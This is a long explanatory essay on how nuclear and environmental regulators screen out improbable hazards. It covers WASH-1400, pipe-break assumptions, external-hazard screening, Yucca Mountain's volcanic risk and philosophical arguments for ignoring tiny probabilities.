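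allowed frequency = k ÷ (release)^a

The constant k sets how strict the limit is, and a sets how much stricter it becomes for large accidents. If a is 1, an accident that releases ten times as much must be ten times rarer. Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he made his line steeper than this. If a is 1.5, for example, the larger accident must be about 32 times rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any one person from a reactor that met Farmer's limit and suggested this risk would be negligible.

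Farmer's graph doesn't exclude any accident as too improbable, and it sets a stricter limit for worse accidents. DOE's aircraft cutoff doesn't become stricter as the consequences get worse. Farmer's method works only if someone can estimate how often accidents that have never happened would occur.

A dispute over reactor shutdown systems showed how hard it was to estimate the odds of rare failures. Everyday faults, such as a loss of water to the steam supply, require the control rods to stop the reactor. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's advisers, estimated that the rods would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Each reactor had such a fault roughly once a year, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year. GE put the odds of failure at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called that estimate "nonsense", and experts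 in three countries settled on odds between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several back-ups at once. Suppose two devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, they will both fail on the same attempt about once in a million. If there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of a manufacturing defect that disables both, the combined risk is about 100 times higher, and adding a third or fourth identical device barely reduces it. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

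The dispute led AEC staff to write down an informal goal of one in a million a year for a major accident, and one in 10 million a year for any single scenario. Nobody could check the second figure against experience, because showing with 95 percent confidence that an event is rarer than that would take about 30 million reactor-years without one, or 30,000 years of running 1,000 reactors.

### The Reactor Safety Study

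In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents. His project, known as WASH-1400, took three years, 60 people and about $4 million, and became the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. His team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed for the US missile programme. To build one, an analyst starts with a failure, such as no water reaching the core, and works back to the broken parts and mistakes that could cause it. The team combined fault trees with event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first fault.

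Before most of that work was done, Rasmussen gave the AEC a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The draft report of August 1974 put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that experts had long assumed for a meltdown and nearly 6,000 times the AEC's figure for Class 9 accidents. At that rate, 100 reactors running for 40 years would have about a 21 percent chance of at least one such accident. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk, much more than the sudden breaks of large pipes that had dominated reactor design.

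The executive summary of the final report, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), gave more reassuring numbers. It put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in 2 million for lightning. The risk of death could be this low even with a fairly high chance of meltdown because the study expected most accidents to do little harm to the public. But its comparison with other disasters left out later cancers, since it counted only deaths soon after an accident. It also compared calculated reactor risks with risks known from long records. The study estimated that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

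A review group that the NRC appointed in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's error bounds were in general "greatly understated", though it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The size of the error matters especially for a cutoff, because if an estimate of one in 10 million could be wrong by a factor of 100, the event may really have a chance of one in 100,000.

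The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979 and disavowed the executive summary. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the NRC's own blog, calls this "a public humiliation". Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident involved weaknesses that Rasmussen's team had identified, and it restored the study's reputation. It showed that the method could find problems the design-basis approach had missed, although a single accident could not show that the calculated frequencies were right.

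In 1980 the NRC withdrew the Class 9 exclusion, chiefly because it ruled out the accidents that dominated the risk according to WASH-1400. New impact statements had to discuss the probabilities and consequences of meltdowns. Most commissioners expected the conclusions to stay much the same. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford objected that saying so in advance was incompatible with an "even-handed reappraisal".

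### Reassurance or consistency?

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that US regulators used probability to keep catastrophic accidents out of formal consideration, after realizing that public discussion of them might threaten nuclear power politically. They cite earlier work by Wellock, the NRC's historian, whose 2021 article gives considerable evidence of this motive. The AEC's general manager hoped Rasmussen would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted any study of consequences and quipped that he would oppose the project if it showed a single death. He agreed to it only after hearing Rasmussen's favourable rough estimate. Meanwhile, the AEC held off EPA by promising that the study would deal with Class 9 accidents.

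Wellock also describes people who wanted better engineering decisions. Farmer was trying to replace arbitrary judgments with a consistent rule. GE, which had an obvious commercial interest, had argued that designing for a few dramatic accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. Saul Levine, who ran WASH-1400 day to day, wanted a tool to settle disputes such as the one over failed shutdowns.

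Both motives were clearly present, but the order of events counts against the simplest version of Downer and Ramana's account. The AEC excluded Class 9 accidents on judgment alone, before it had a credible calculation, and the calculation later helped end the exclusion. Downer and Ramana also argue that nobody can really know such small probabilities, and that argument does not depend on why the AEC wanted them.

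### The vessel that must not burst

A reactor has no back-up for the steel pressure vessel around its core. If the vessel burst, the core could lose its cooling water and fragments could pierce the containment. In 1965 advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked for better manufacture and inspection of vessels, and for designs that could cope with a rupture. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made vessels, said he believed the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". In 1967 the AEC issued stricter manufacturing and inspection criteria but did not require protection against a burst.

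In Britain, engineers call the corresponding claim "incredibility of failure". An operator who makes it must show that the vessel will not fail, since it cannot show that the plant would survive if it did. The case usually has four parts: sound design and manufacture, a test above normal operating pressure, an analysis of how cracks could cause failure, and monitoring that would give warning. For the crack analysis, British engineers commonly aim for a margin of two:

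crack size that causes failure ÷ (largest crack that inspectors might miss + growth during service) ≥ 2

If a crack 30 millimetres deep could break the vessel and cracks might grow by 3 millimetres in service, inspectors must be able to find any crack deeper than 12 millimetres. An assessor can check each of these quantities, which makes the case more persuasive than a bare claim of one in 10 million. But the parts of the case are not fully independent. A mistake about the steel's toughness, for example, would affect both the choice of material and the crack analysis.

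### The pipe that must break

Regulators take the opposite approach to the largest coolant pipe. US designers must assume that it snaps in two instantly and that water pours from both ends, a "double-ended guillotine break", although engineers consider this extremely unlikely. Regulators seem to treat the two failures differently because designers can provide pumps and tanks to replace water lost through a broken pipe but have no comparable remedy for a burst vessel.

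Idaho National Laboratory has challenged the assumption that a reactor coolant pipe could suddenly break in two. In *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements*, Weaver, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found no such break in the coolant systems of commercial reactors in more than 20,000 reactor-years, across 647 reactors in 35 countries. They cite estimates of 1 in 1 trillion to 1 in 10 trillion per reactor-year for a break caused directly by a growing crack. The pipes are made of ductile steels, so a crack should cause a detectable leak well before the pipe breaks. Weaver and colleagues estimate that protecting against the break costs hundreds of millions of dollars per reactor over its lifetime, and they want the NRC to remove it from the design basis by formally changing its rules.

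Regulators have already relaxed part of the requirement. *10 CFR 50 App A*, the US design criteria, lets designers leave out the dynamic effects of a pipe rupture, such as the broken pipe whipping about, if they show that the probability of rupture is "extremely low". Germany went further in 1981 and based its calculations of these effects on a leak no larger than a tenth of the pipe's cross-section. The remaining US dispute is largely about how much emergency cooling and containment capacity a plant needs.

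No breaks have occurred in 20,000 reactor-years of operation, but the true frequency could still be as high as one per 6,700 reactor-years, at 95 percent confidence. The one-in-trillions estimates therefore depend almost entirely on models of how cracks grow. Analyses before 1989 left out stress corrosion cracking, which inspectors have found since 2021 in pipes connected to the main coolant system at several French reactors. Weaver and colleagues reply that inspectors found the French cracks before any pipe failed, and that newer models include stress corrosion.

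Inspection has not always worked so well. At the Mihama plant in Japan in 2004, a large pipe outside the reactor's main coolant system burst and killed five workers. Its wall had thinned from 10 millimetres to 1.4 over 28 years without adequate inspection. The accident shows that a pipe can weaken for decades and still fail without warning if nobody checks it. It is weak evidence of how often main coolant pipes would break, because the Mihama pipe was carbon steel, which corrodes more readily than the steels used in those pipes.

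Earthquakes add more to the total probability of a break than slow cracking does. The laboratory's report puts the chance of an earthquake causing a break at between one in 10 million and one in a million a year, at least 100,000 times the estimate for cracking alone. It describes these older figures as too cautious, since no earthquake is known to have caused such a break. Whether the break counts as incredible depends on the cutoff. The report says that analysts typically call an event non-credible below one in 100,000 a year, and elsewhere that they sometimes use a cutoff of one in a million to one in 10 million. A break caused by an earthquake would be non-credible under the first cutoff, but not under a cutoff of one in 10 million.

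## How is a hazard screened out of a nuclear safety analysis?

A sudden pipe break is only one of the events that could start an accident. Hazards from outside the plant alone run to dozens, from earthquakes to jellyfish in the cooling water, and analysts cannot model them all in detail. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. List every hazard that might affect the plant.
2. Drop any hazard that cannot occur at the site, that develops slowly enough for staff to deal with it, or that could do no more damage than an event the plant can already withstand. If a broader hazard already covers it, count it there.
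3. For each remaining hazard, estimate an upper bound on how often it would occur and how much damage it would do.
4. Compare the result with a cutoff.
5. Model whatever is left in the probabilistic risk assessment.

### From 97 hazards to four

*Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) describes how the engineering firm Tractebel screened hazards for Belgium's two nuclear sites, Doel and Tihange. The firm began with 73 natural hazards and 24 human-made ones. It first dropped permafrost, sandstorms and avalanches because they could not occur close enough to either site. The engineers dropped tsunamis at Tihange, which stands on a river, but had to check the possible water level at Doel. They dropped hail because tornado debris and aircraft crashes would do more damage, and rodent infestations because staff would have time to respond.

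Volcanic ash took more work to screen out because Germany's West Eifel volcanic field is about 125 kilometres from Tihange, within the 300-kilometre screening distance that international guidance sets for ash from active volcanoes. The engineers dismissed the hazard because an eruption is unlikely, most of the ash from an earlier eruption fell near the volcano, and the prevailing wind does not blow from there towards the plant.

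For hazards that remained after these checks, the firm used two numerical cutoffs. It could drop a hazard that occurred less than once in a million years, or less than once in 10 million years if slightly worse conditions would cause much more damage. It could also drop a hazard that added no more than about one in 10 million a year to core damage frequency.

A meteorite strike shows how the calculation works. A meteorite must be about 100 metres across to leave a crater, and one that size hits the Earth less than once in 5,200 years. Its blast could damage ordinary buildings up to 24.8 kilometres away. Allowing 1 kilometre for the radius of the nuclear site, the strike would have to land within a circle of about 2,100 square kilometres, out of 510 million for the whole Earth:

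(1 ÷ 5,200) × (2,100 ÷ 510,000,000) ≈ 0.8 in a billion per year

A meteorite strike would still fall below the cutoff if this estimate were 1,000 times too low. The case for dropping solar storms was much weaker. Tractebel assumed that an extreme storm reaches the Earth about once in 150 years and could cut off the outside electricity that a plant needs for normal cooling. The engineers then divided the frequency by ten because they judged that such a storm had a 10% chance of severely affecting a Belgian plant. Even with this reduction, the core damage frequency was close to the cutoff, and above it for some reactors.

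Golovchuk and Van Opstal applied the cutoff flexibly. They counted solar storms, lightning, high winds and nine other hazards under "loss of off-site power", and assumed that the frequency already in the plant's model was high enough to cover them all. That is reasonable for estimating how often power cuts happen, but a severe solar storm can damage many transformers at once, so it may cause a longer cut than usual. The other hazards that remained after screening were earthquakes, flooding and loss of the main cooling water.

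### Three types of screening

*Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, distinguishes three types of screening. Deterministic screening relies on a rule, standard practice or judgment, as when the Belgian engineers screened out sandstorms. Absolute frequency screening excludes any event rarer than a fixed cutoff, whatever the plant. In relative screening, which depends on the plant's design, the analyst estimates how likely the event is to damage that plant's core and compares the estimate with a threshold.

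An absolute cutoff is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how vulnerable a plant is. A flood that occurs once in 100,000 years may be harmless at a plant on high ground and disastrous at one beside the sea. Relative screening accounts for this difference, so analysts at two plants can reach different decisions about the same hazard. This is especially likely if the cutoff is a percentage of each plant's total risk, because the cutoff then falls as a plant becomes safer.

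The main US standard lets analysts drop a hazard on any of three grounds. The first is that the plant meets the NRC's review criteria for that hazard. The second is that the event the plant was designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years and would have less than a one-in-ten chance of damaging the core. The third is that the hazard's core damage frequency is below one in a million a year, which is also the result of multiplying the two limits in the second. In each case, analysts must walk around the plant and its surroundings to confirm that nothing there contradicts the documents.

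### What the 2019 survey found

The Nuclear Energy Agency collected values from six countries and several international bodies, but it listed screening values and design basis values together. Frazer-Nash Consultancy's *Underpinning the UK Nuclear Design Basis Criterion for Naturally Occurring External Hazards* (2020), a study for the British regulator, pointed out that the two had been confused. Analysts can use only a screening value to leave a hazard out of the risk model, because they still have to consider events more severe than the design basis. The following screening values are for nuclear power plants.

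| Country or body | Analysts may leave out a hazard if it causes | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, current standard at the time | Core damage less than once in 1 million years | Mean |
| United States, older NRC report | Core damage less than once in 10 million years | Mean |
| European research project (ASAMPSA_E) | Fuel damage less than once in 10 million years | Not stated |
| Canada, existing reactors | A large release of radioactivity less than once in 10 million years | Not stated |
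| Switzerland | Core or fuel damage less than once in 1 billion years | Mean |

The design-basis values are much higher. The survey did not cover Britain, so the British entry comes from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *External Hazards* (2018), a guide for its inspectors.

| Country or body | Hazard | Plant must withstand an event expected once in | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western European regulators' association | Natural hazards | 10,000 years or more | Above the median |
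| Britain | Natural hazards | 10,000 years | 84th percentile, as a starting point |
| Canada | Earthquake | 10,000 years | Not stated |
| Finland | Earthquakes and most other external hazards | 100,000 years | Median |
| Germany | Earthquake | 100,000 years | Median |
| Germany | Flood | 10,000 years | Not stated |
| Germany | Wind and snow | 1,000 to 10,000 years | Not stated |
| Russia | Natural hazards | 10,000 years | 95 percent confidence |
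| Russia | Human-made hazards | 1 million years | Not stated |

The Swiss cutoff is 1,000 times lower than the US one for the same kind of damage. The gap may be smaller in practice, because Swiss analysts may also drop a hazard whose effect on core damage frequency is "negligible". Canada's cutoff applies only to large releases. If one core damage accident in ten led to a large release, the Canadian cutoff would allow the same core damage frequency as the US one.

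Most of the documents in the survey give no reason for their screening values. Frazer-Nash Consultancy suspects that regulators took them largely from the results of existing risk models, but could not find a rationale for them. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests that leaving out events rarer than one in 10 million a year may be justified because nuclear risk assessments already leave out wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries.

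That argument is weak, because the omission of wars could be a gap in the assessments. The agency's other example, a meteorite more than 5 kilometres across, is better. The agency puts the chance of such a strike at 5 in 100 million a year, and a reactor accident would add little to a disaster of that size.

### Mean, median or upper bound?

Few of the documents specify which estimate of a hazard's frequency, such as the mean or the median, an analyst should compare with the cutoff. The choice matters because estimates for rare events are usually skewed, so the true frequency could be somewhat lower than the central estimate or very much higher. The true frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median. The mean is the average over all possible values, and a small chance of a very high frequency can pull it far above the median.

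Analysts often use a lognormal distribution, which becomes a bell curve when they plot frequencies on a logarithmic scale. If σ measures its spread, then:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

84th percentile = median × e^σ

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645σ)

Suppose analysts assess two hazards against a cutoff of one in a million a year. For hazard A, the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, so σ is 1.4. Analysts know less about hazard B, so its 95th percentile is 100 times the median, and σ is 2.8. The table gives the estimated core damage frequencies in millionths per year.

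| Estimate compared with the cutoff | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 (drop) | 0.05 (drop) |
| Mean | 1.3 (keep) | 2.5 (keep) |
| 84th percentile | 2.0 (keep) | 0.8 (drop) |
| 95th percentile | 5.0 (keep) | 5.0 (keep) |

Hazard B has a median ten times lower than hazard A's, but its mean is almost twice as high. An analyst who used medians would drop both hazards and consider B the safer one to ignore. The mean is better for screening because the means of separate hazards add up to the mean of the total, which is not generally true of medians or percentiles.

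A percentile that looks cautious can fall below the mean. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the 84th percentile to be higher than the mean except in highly skewed distributions. In a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the 84th percentile when the 95th percentile is more than about 27 times the median.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Finland's design-basis value seems ten times stricter than Britain's, but Finland uses a median and Britain a higher percentile. Frazer-Nash Consultancy thinks the British method may give about the same severity as a mean estimate for an event expected once in 100,000 years. In that case, Finland's rule may be no stricter than Britain's.

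### Why Britain stops at one in 10,000

British regulators call an accidental aircraft crash or a nearby explosion a discrete hazard, and analysts can give it a single frequency. The Office for Nuclear Regulation allows them to drop it if that frequency is below one in 10 million a year. A flood has no single frequency, because small floods are common and large ones rare. Analysts instead draw a hazard curve, which shows how often the water will exceed each height. Some point on the curve lies below any cutoff, so analysts can drop a natural hazard only if it cannot occur at the site or poses no significant threat to safety.

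Designers still have to choose a point on the curve. For discrete hazards and faults inside the plant, Britain includes events down to one in 100,000 a year, using a best estimate. For natural hazards, it includes events only down to one in 10,000 a year but requires a conservative estimate of severity. The regulator regards the two approaches as equivalent.

Britain stops earlier for natural hazards because measurements usually cover only decades, and analysts must extrapolate from them to events that occur once in many thousands of years. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives a made-up example in which an extreme event reaches 1 metre once in 10 years and 2 metres once in 1,000. A curve through those points may level off at 3 metres or keep rising, depending on whether the analyst assumes a physical limit.

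According to Frazer-Nash Consultancy, the regulator and plant operators discussed the British figure in the 1980s, as the Torness and Heysham 2 power stations neared completion. Estimates for rarer events were so uncertain that designing for their upper limits might have made it impossible to build a nuclear plant. That uncertainty is a good reason not to base a design on such estimates, but an event is no less dangerous because it is difficult to build for. In the 1990s, reviews of the first British plants gave some reassurance because they found that external hazards did not dominate the risk.

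The 2020 study tested the figure by estimating how much risk came from events beyond it. The team built simplified models of a pressurized water reactor for earthquakes, floods and lightning. For each level of severity, it multiplied the event's frequency by the chance of core damage, then added the results.

In the main flood case, water between 8.8 and 10 metres high would occur about 9.2 times in a million years and cut off the plant's main source of cooling. The team estimated a 3.9 percent chance of core damage after that, or 0.36 cases in a million years. Water above 10 metres would occur 2.3 times in a million years and was certain to damage the core. Lower floods added almost nothing, so the total was about 2.7 cases of core damage in a million years.

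The best estimate for earthquakes, based on a hazard curve for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, was 2.5 in a million. The table gives the results for which the team also published a breakdown. The last three columns split each core damage frequency according to how rare the event was.

| Case | Core damage, millionths per year | More frequent than 1 in 10,000 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Rarer than 1 in 100,000 |
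|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, curve with a longer tail | 4.4 | Very little | 15% | About 85% |
| Earthquake, upper-bound curve | 8.8 | Very little | 35% | About 65% |
| Earthquake, weaker equipment | 26 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Flood, main case | 2.7 | Negligible | 2% | 98% |
| Flood, cooling lost at 7.8 metres | 4.2 | Negligible | 38% | 62% |
| Lightning, main case | 0.00025 | 70% | 18% | 12% |

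Most of the earthquake and flood risk came from events well beyond the design basis, so using a design-basis value as a screening cutoff would be a serious mistake. An analyst who ignored every flood rarer than one in 100,000 a year would miss 98 percent of the risk in the main case.

The margin built into the plant also mattered more than the choice of hazard curve. Core damage frequency rose tenfold when the team assumed weaker equipment, giving several important systems and structures a 2 percent chance of failing in the design-basis earthquake. The upper-bound hazard curve raised it only 3.5 times. Frazer-Nash Consultancy concluded that one in 10,000 is a reasonable design value if regulators give equal attention to these margins. The Office for Nuclear Regulation already requires operators to show that an event slightly worse than the design basis would not cause a sudden jump in harm,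 and to study much more severe events.

The evidence is limited because the models were simple and the team set many core damage probabilities partly by judgment. The flood result depends heavily on where the team placed the 10-metre mark. The earthquake model assumed that similar parts within one system always fail together and that failures in different systems are independent.

The British lightning result is also hard to reconcile with the Belgian one. Golovchuk and Van Opstal estimate the chance of core damage from lightning at up to roughly one in 10 million a year, about 400 times the British figure. They started from the 21 power losses that lightning caused at US plants in 1,226 reactor-years and adjusted for Belgium's fewer storms, which gives about one power loss in 330 years at Tihange. The British team counted only strikes that damaged the plant's own buildings or the equipment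 inside them, and expected one power loss in about 42,000 years. Under the Swiss screening test, lightning could be screened out using the British figure but not the Belgian one.

### The volcano at Yucca Mountain

DOE applied in 2008 for a licence to bury spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The project stopped in 2010, when the Obama administration and Congress ended its funding. By then, its scientists had spent three decades deciding which hazards to include in the safety analysis.

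Rechard, Freeze and Perry (2014), in *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, describe three grounds for leaving something out of the analysis: a regulation excluded it, it was too improbable, or it would make no significant difference to the radiation dose. For the 2008 application, the project screened 374 features, events and processes, from rock fractures to earthquakes and corrosion, and excluded 222 of them. According to DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety report in the application, analysts then grouped the rest into broader scenarios and screened those by the same criteria.

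Under EPA's 2008 rule, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces, the analysis must leave out events with less than one chance in 100 million a year. The probability of a volcanic event reaching the repository was close to this cutoff. Seven small volcanic cones stand within 47 kilometres of the site, and the youngest erupted about 77,000 years ago. To estimate the probability, scientists multiplied the rate of volcanic events in the region by the chance that one would reach the repository.

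An early estimate put the frequency between 1 and 10 in a billion a year, at or below the cutoff of 10 in a billion. Two years later, scientists at Los Alamos widened the range to between 0.33 and 47 in a billion. The project then asked ten experts, chosen from 70 nominees, to assess how often volcanic events occurred in the region and where future ones were likely. Their work, completed in 1996, led to the estimate of one chance in 63 million a year, or about 16 in a billion, given in the Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management's *Understanding the potential for volcanoes at Yucca Mountain*.

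Volcanic disruption therefore stayed in the analysis, but its estimated probability was only 1.6 times the cutoff, and the earlier range had spanned a factor of about 140. The choice between a mean and a median could easily have changed the decision. If 16 in a billion is a mean and the distribution is lognormal, the median falls below the cutoff whenever the 95th percentile is more than about five times the median. In a 2000 assessment, the project's analysts used a median hazard curve when they screened out earthquake damage to waste containers, but the 2008 assessment included that damage.

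Keeping volcanic eruptions in the analysis did not disqualify the site, but it required analysts to calculate the dose an eruption would cause and weight it by its probability. It also required more fieldwork, including an aerial survey and drilling to find buried volcanoes. Rechard and colleagues note that the volcanic hazard was among both the first and the last subjects the project studied.

Before 2008, EPA had expressed the cutoff as one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. For an event that is equally likely every year, this is equivalent to the later cutoff of one in 100 million a year. But EPA also extended the period for which the repository had to meet a dose limit to a million years. Over that period, an event with a yearly chance of one in 100 million has about a 1 percent chance of happening. Keeping the total chance at one in 10,000 would have required a yearly cutoff 100 times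 lower.

The rules can also give different results for an event that happens only once. Suppose there is a 5-in-100,000 chance that a manufacturing flaw will make a container fail soon after burial. That is less than one in 10,000 over the whole 10,000-year period, so the old rule excludes it. But nearly all the chance falls in the first few years, when it far exceeds one in 100 million a year, so the new rule includes it. An analyst could still get it excluded by averaging the chance over 10,000 years, which gives 5 in a billion a year, although such a flaw would not cause failures evenly over time.

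The project kept early container failures in its 2008 analysis. It still used the older form of the cutoff to exclude a nuclear chain reaction inside a container, whose probability it estimated at less than one in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The largest part of that probability came from mistakes in loading the containers, which happens only once for each container. But a chain reaction would also have required a later breach of the container, so there was a better reason in this case to spread the probability over time.

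## Is there a good reason to ignore a small probability?

A regulator who ignores an unlikely hazard may be relying on either of two claims. The practical claim is that time and money are limited, so regulators should deal with larger risks first. The principled claim is that a probability below some level should count as zero, even for a decision-maker with unlimited time. DOE made only the practical claim for its aircraft cutoff. FDA came closer to the principled claim when it approved the two cosmetic dyes, because it had already estimated their cancer risk.

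### Limited time and money

Cyril Comar, who ran environmental assessment at an electricity research institute, published a short defence of cutoffs in *Science* in 1979, which Whipple reprinted in the 1985 workshop's proceedings. Comar proposed four rules:

1. Eliminate any risk that carries no benefit or is easy to avoid.
2. Eliminate any risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more, unless the benefits clearly override it.
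3. Ignore for the time being any risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or less, unless the first rule covers it.
4. Study the risks in between, and weigh the risk of acting against the risk of not acting.

Comar compared small risks with the risks people already face. In 1975 an American child aged one to four had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying that year, and an extra annual risk of 1 in 100,000 would have raised it by 1.4 percent. He argued that attempts to remove such risks for "the unfortunate few" tend to increase the risks for everyone else. But his lower limit allowed far more risk than FDA's. Over 70 years, 1 in 100,000 a year comes to about 1 in 1,400. In a country of 330 million people, if everyone faced that risk, about 3,300 would die from it each year.

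Whipple's reasons for a cutoff were mostly administrative. In *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he writes that case-by-case decisions become too cumbersome as laboratories identify more suspect substances. A cutoff makes regulation more predictable for industry and spares government scientists from judging risks too small to measure. He also warned that excessive caution about uncertain risks can lead to "unwise risk transfers". For example, banning a preservative with a tiny suspected cancer risk might cause more food poisoning. That is a good reason to compare the risks of both options, but a cutoff prevents such a transfer only if the suspected risk happens to fall below it.

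Screening out small risks can save regulators a lot of money. Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals to review, and a quick check costs $20,000 while a full analysis costs $1 million. If the quick check eliminates 800 of them, the agency spends $220 million instead of $1 billion. *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management* (Mumpower, 1986) concluded that a cutoff will usually do some good or at least no harm, although in some circumstances the risk regulators actually tolerate can be very different from the nominal level.

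The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, accepts that savings like these could justify some cutoffs, but argues that nobody has a sound method for telling which ones. To find out whether a shortcut is worth the errors it causes, an agency would have to compare its results with those of the full analysis, and doing that analysis would eliminate the savings. Every shortcut has this problem, but an agency can partly solve it by fully analysing a random sample of the chemicals it dropped. The sample could easily miss a rare mistake, though it would probably reveal a common one. If 8 of the 800 dropped chemicals were dangerous, a sample of 50 would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all of them.

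Adler also considers whether a fixed number might keep officials from skewing the analysis to suit themselves or the firms they regulate. He doubts it, since checking a risk estimate is much harder than checking whether a car is going 55 miles per hour. At the Los Alamos waste store, the contractor adjusted its estimate until it fell below the cutoff, which supports his doubt.

### Counting a small probability as zero

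The principled claim began with a gambling puzzle. In the early eighteenth century the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game, now called the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. In the usual version, the player wins $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value, which is each prize multiplied by its probability and added up, is infinite:

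(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

Hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play the St. Petersburg game. Bernoulli answered that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". According to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), the naturalist Buffon put the limit at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. With Buffon's limit, only the first 13 prizes count and the game is worth about $13. With a limit of one in a million, it is worth about $19.

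Buffon's argument depends on measuring the risk over a single day. The same man has about a 3.6 percent chance of dying within a year, and people his age buy life insurance.

Two philosophers have recently revived the idea. Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) argues that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but does not have to, while Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people ought to ignore them. Monton thinks each person may choose a cutoff, within reason. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, which makes the game worth about $50.

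One of Monton's main concerns is a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In a version from the philosopher Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), a stranger demands someone's wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is real, refusing leads to several deaths on average, so a person who maximizes expected value must hand over the wallet. Ignoring the tiny probability avoids this conclusion. One alternative is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be, but Kosonen finds serious problems with that too.

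Martin Smith adds an argument from ordinary morality. Many people believe that preventing mild headaches, however many, could never justify killing someone. If every headache is equally bad, the death must be infinitely bad, and even a minute chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. It would then be wrong to drive to a pharmacy to buy a friend painkillers, since the driver might kill a pedestrian. The trip is permissible if the driver may ignore that chance. The argument works only if no number of headaches could outweigh a death, and many philosophers reject that premise.

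Even if these arguments succeed, they do little to justify the thresholds regulators use. Monton's cutoff is 2 billion times lower than one in a million. A person could follow his advice, dismiss Pascal's mugger, and still have to study the aircraft crashes, floods and carcinogens that regulators now screen out.

### Where should the line go?

Any particular numerical threshold seems arbitrary. The philosopher Martin Peterson asked in 2002 why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson explain in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that he also rejected two ways to avoid choosing a number. One is to ignore any risk no greater than the natural level of the same risk. But some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart.

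The other approach is to ignore a risk if nobody could ever detect the harm. Peterson objects with an example from Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each add half a percentage point to a person's chance of death. The first raises the chance from almost zero to 0.5 percent, so doctors can identify its victims. The third kills the same number of people, but it raises the chance from 10 to 10.5 percent, and the ordinary variation in deaths hides its victims.

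Peterson concluded that the limit is real but vague, much as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, which is a fair reply to the complaint about exact numbers. For the practical claim, even an arbitrary number will do, as with a speed limit, because it is used to decide what gets attention. Defenders of the principled claim have to explain why a probability loses all its weight at roughly that level. Letting each person choose the limit, as Monton does, may suit private decisions, but Kosonen thinks it less reasonable in ethics, and regulators choose for other people.

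A sharp cutoff also distorts the apparent benefit of safety measures. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people and the cutoff is one in a million a year. A wall that reduces the accident's frequency from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million prevents 0.002 deaths a year on average. An analyst who counts everything below the cutoff as zero will credit the wall with preventing 0.011, more than five times too many. A second wall that reduces the frequency from 0.9 to 0.1 in a million prevents 0.008 deaths a year, four times as many as the first, but the same analyst will credit it with preventing none.

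Kosonen notes a similar problem with using a probability cutoff to solve Pascal's mugging. If the probability of the stranger's threat is just above the cutoff, the threat still succeeds if it is large enough. Moving the cutoff or making it vague changes which threats succeed, but some still will.

### How finely should an analyst describe the outcomes?

Martin Smith gives the example of a man who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half, and both kinds are equally harmful. With a cutoff of 1 in 15,000, he must take the risk of releasing asbestos seriously. But if he lists blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and he may ignore both. If he described the dust in enough detail, every possible result of drilling would fall below the cutoff,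 and he would have nothing on which to base a decision.

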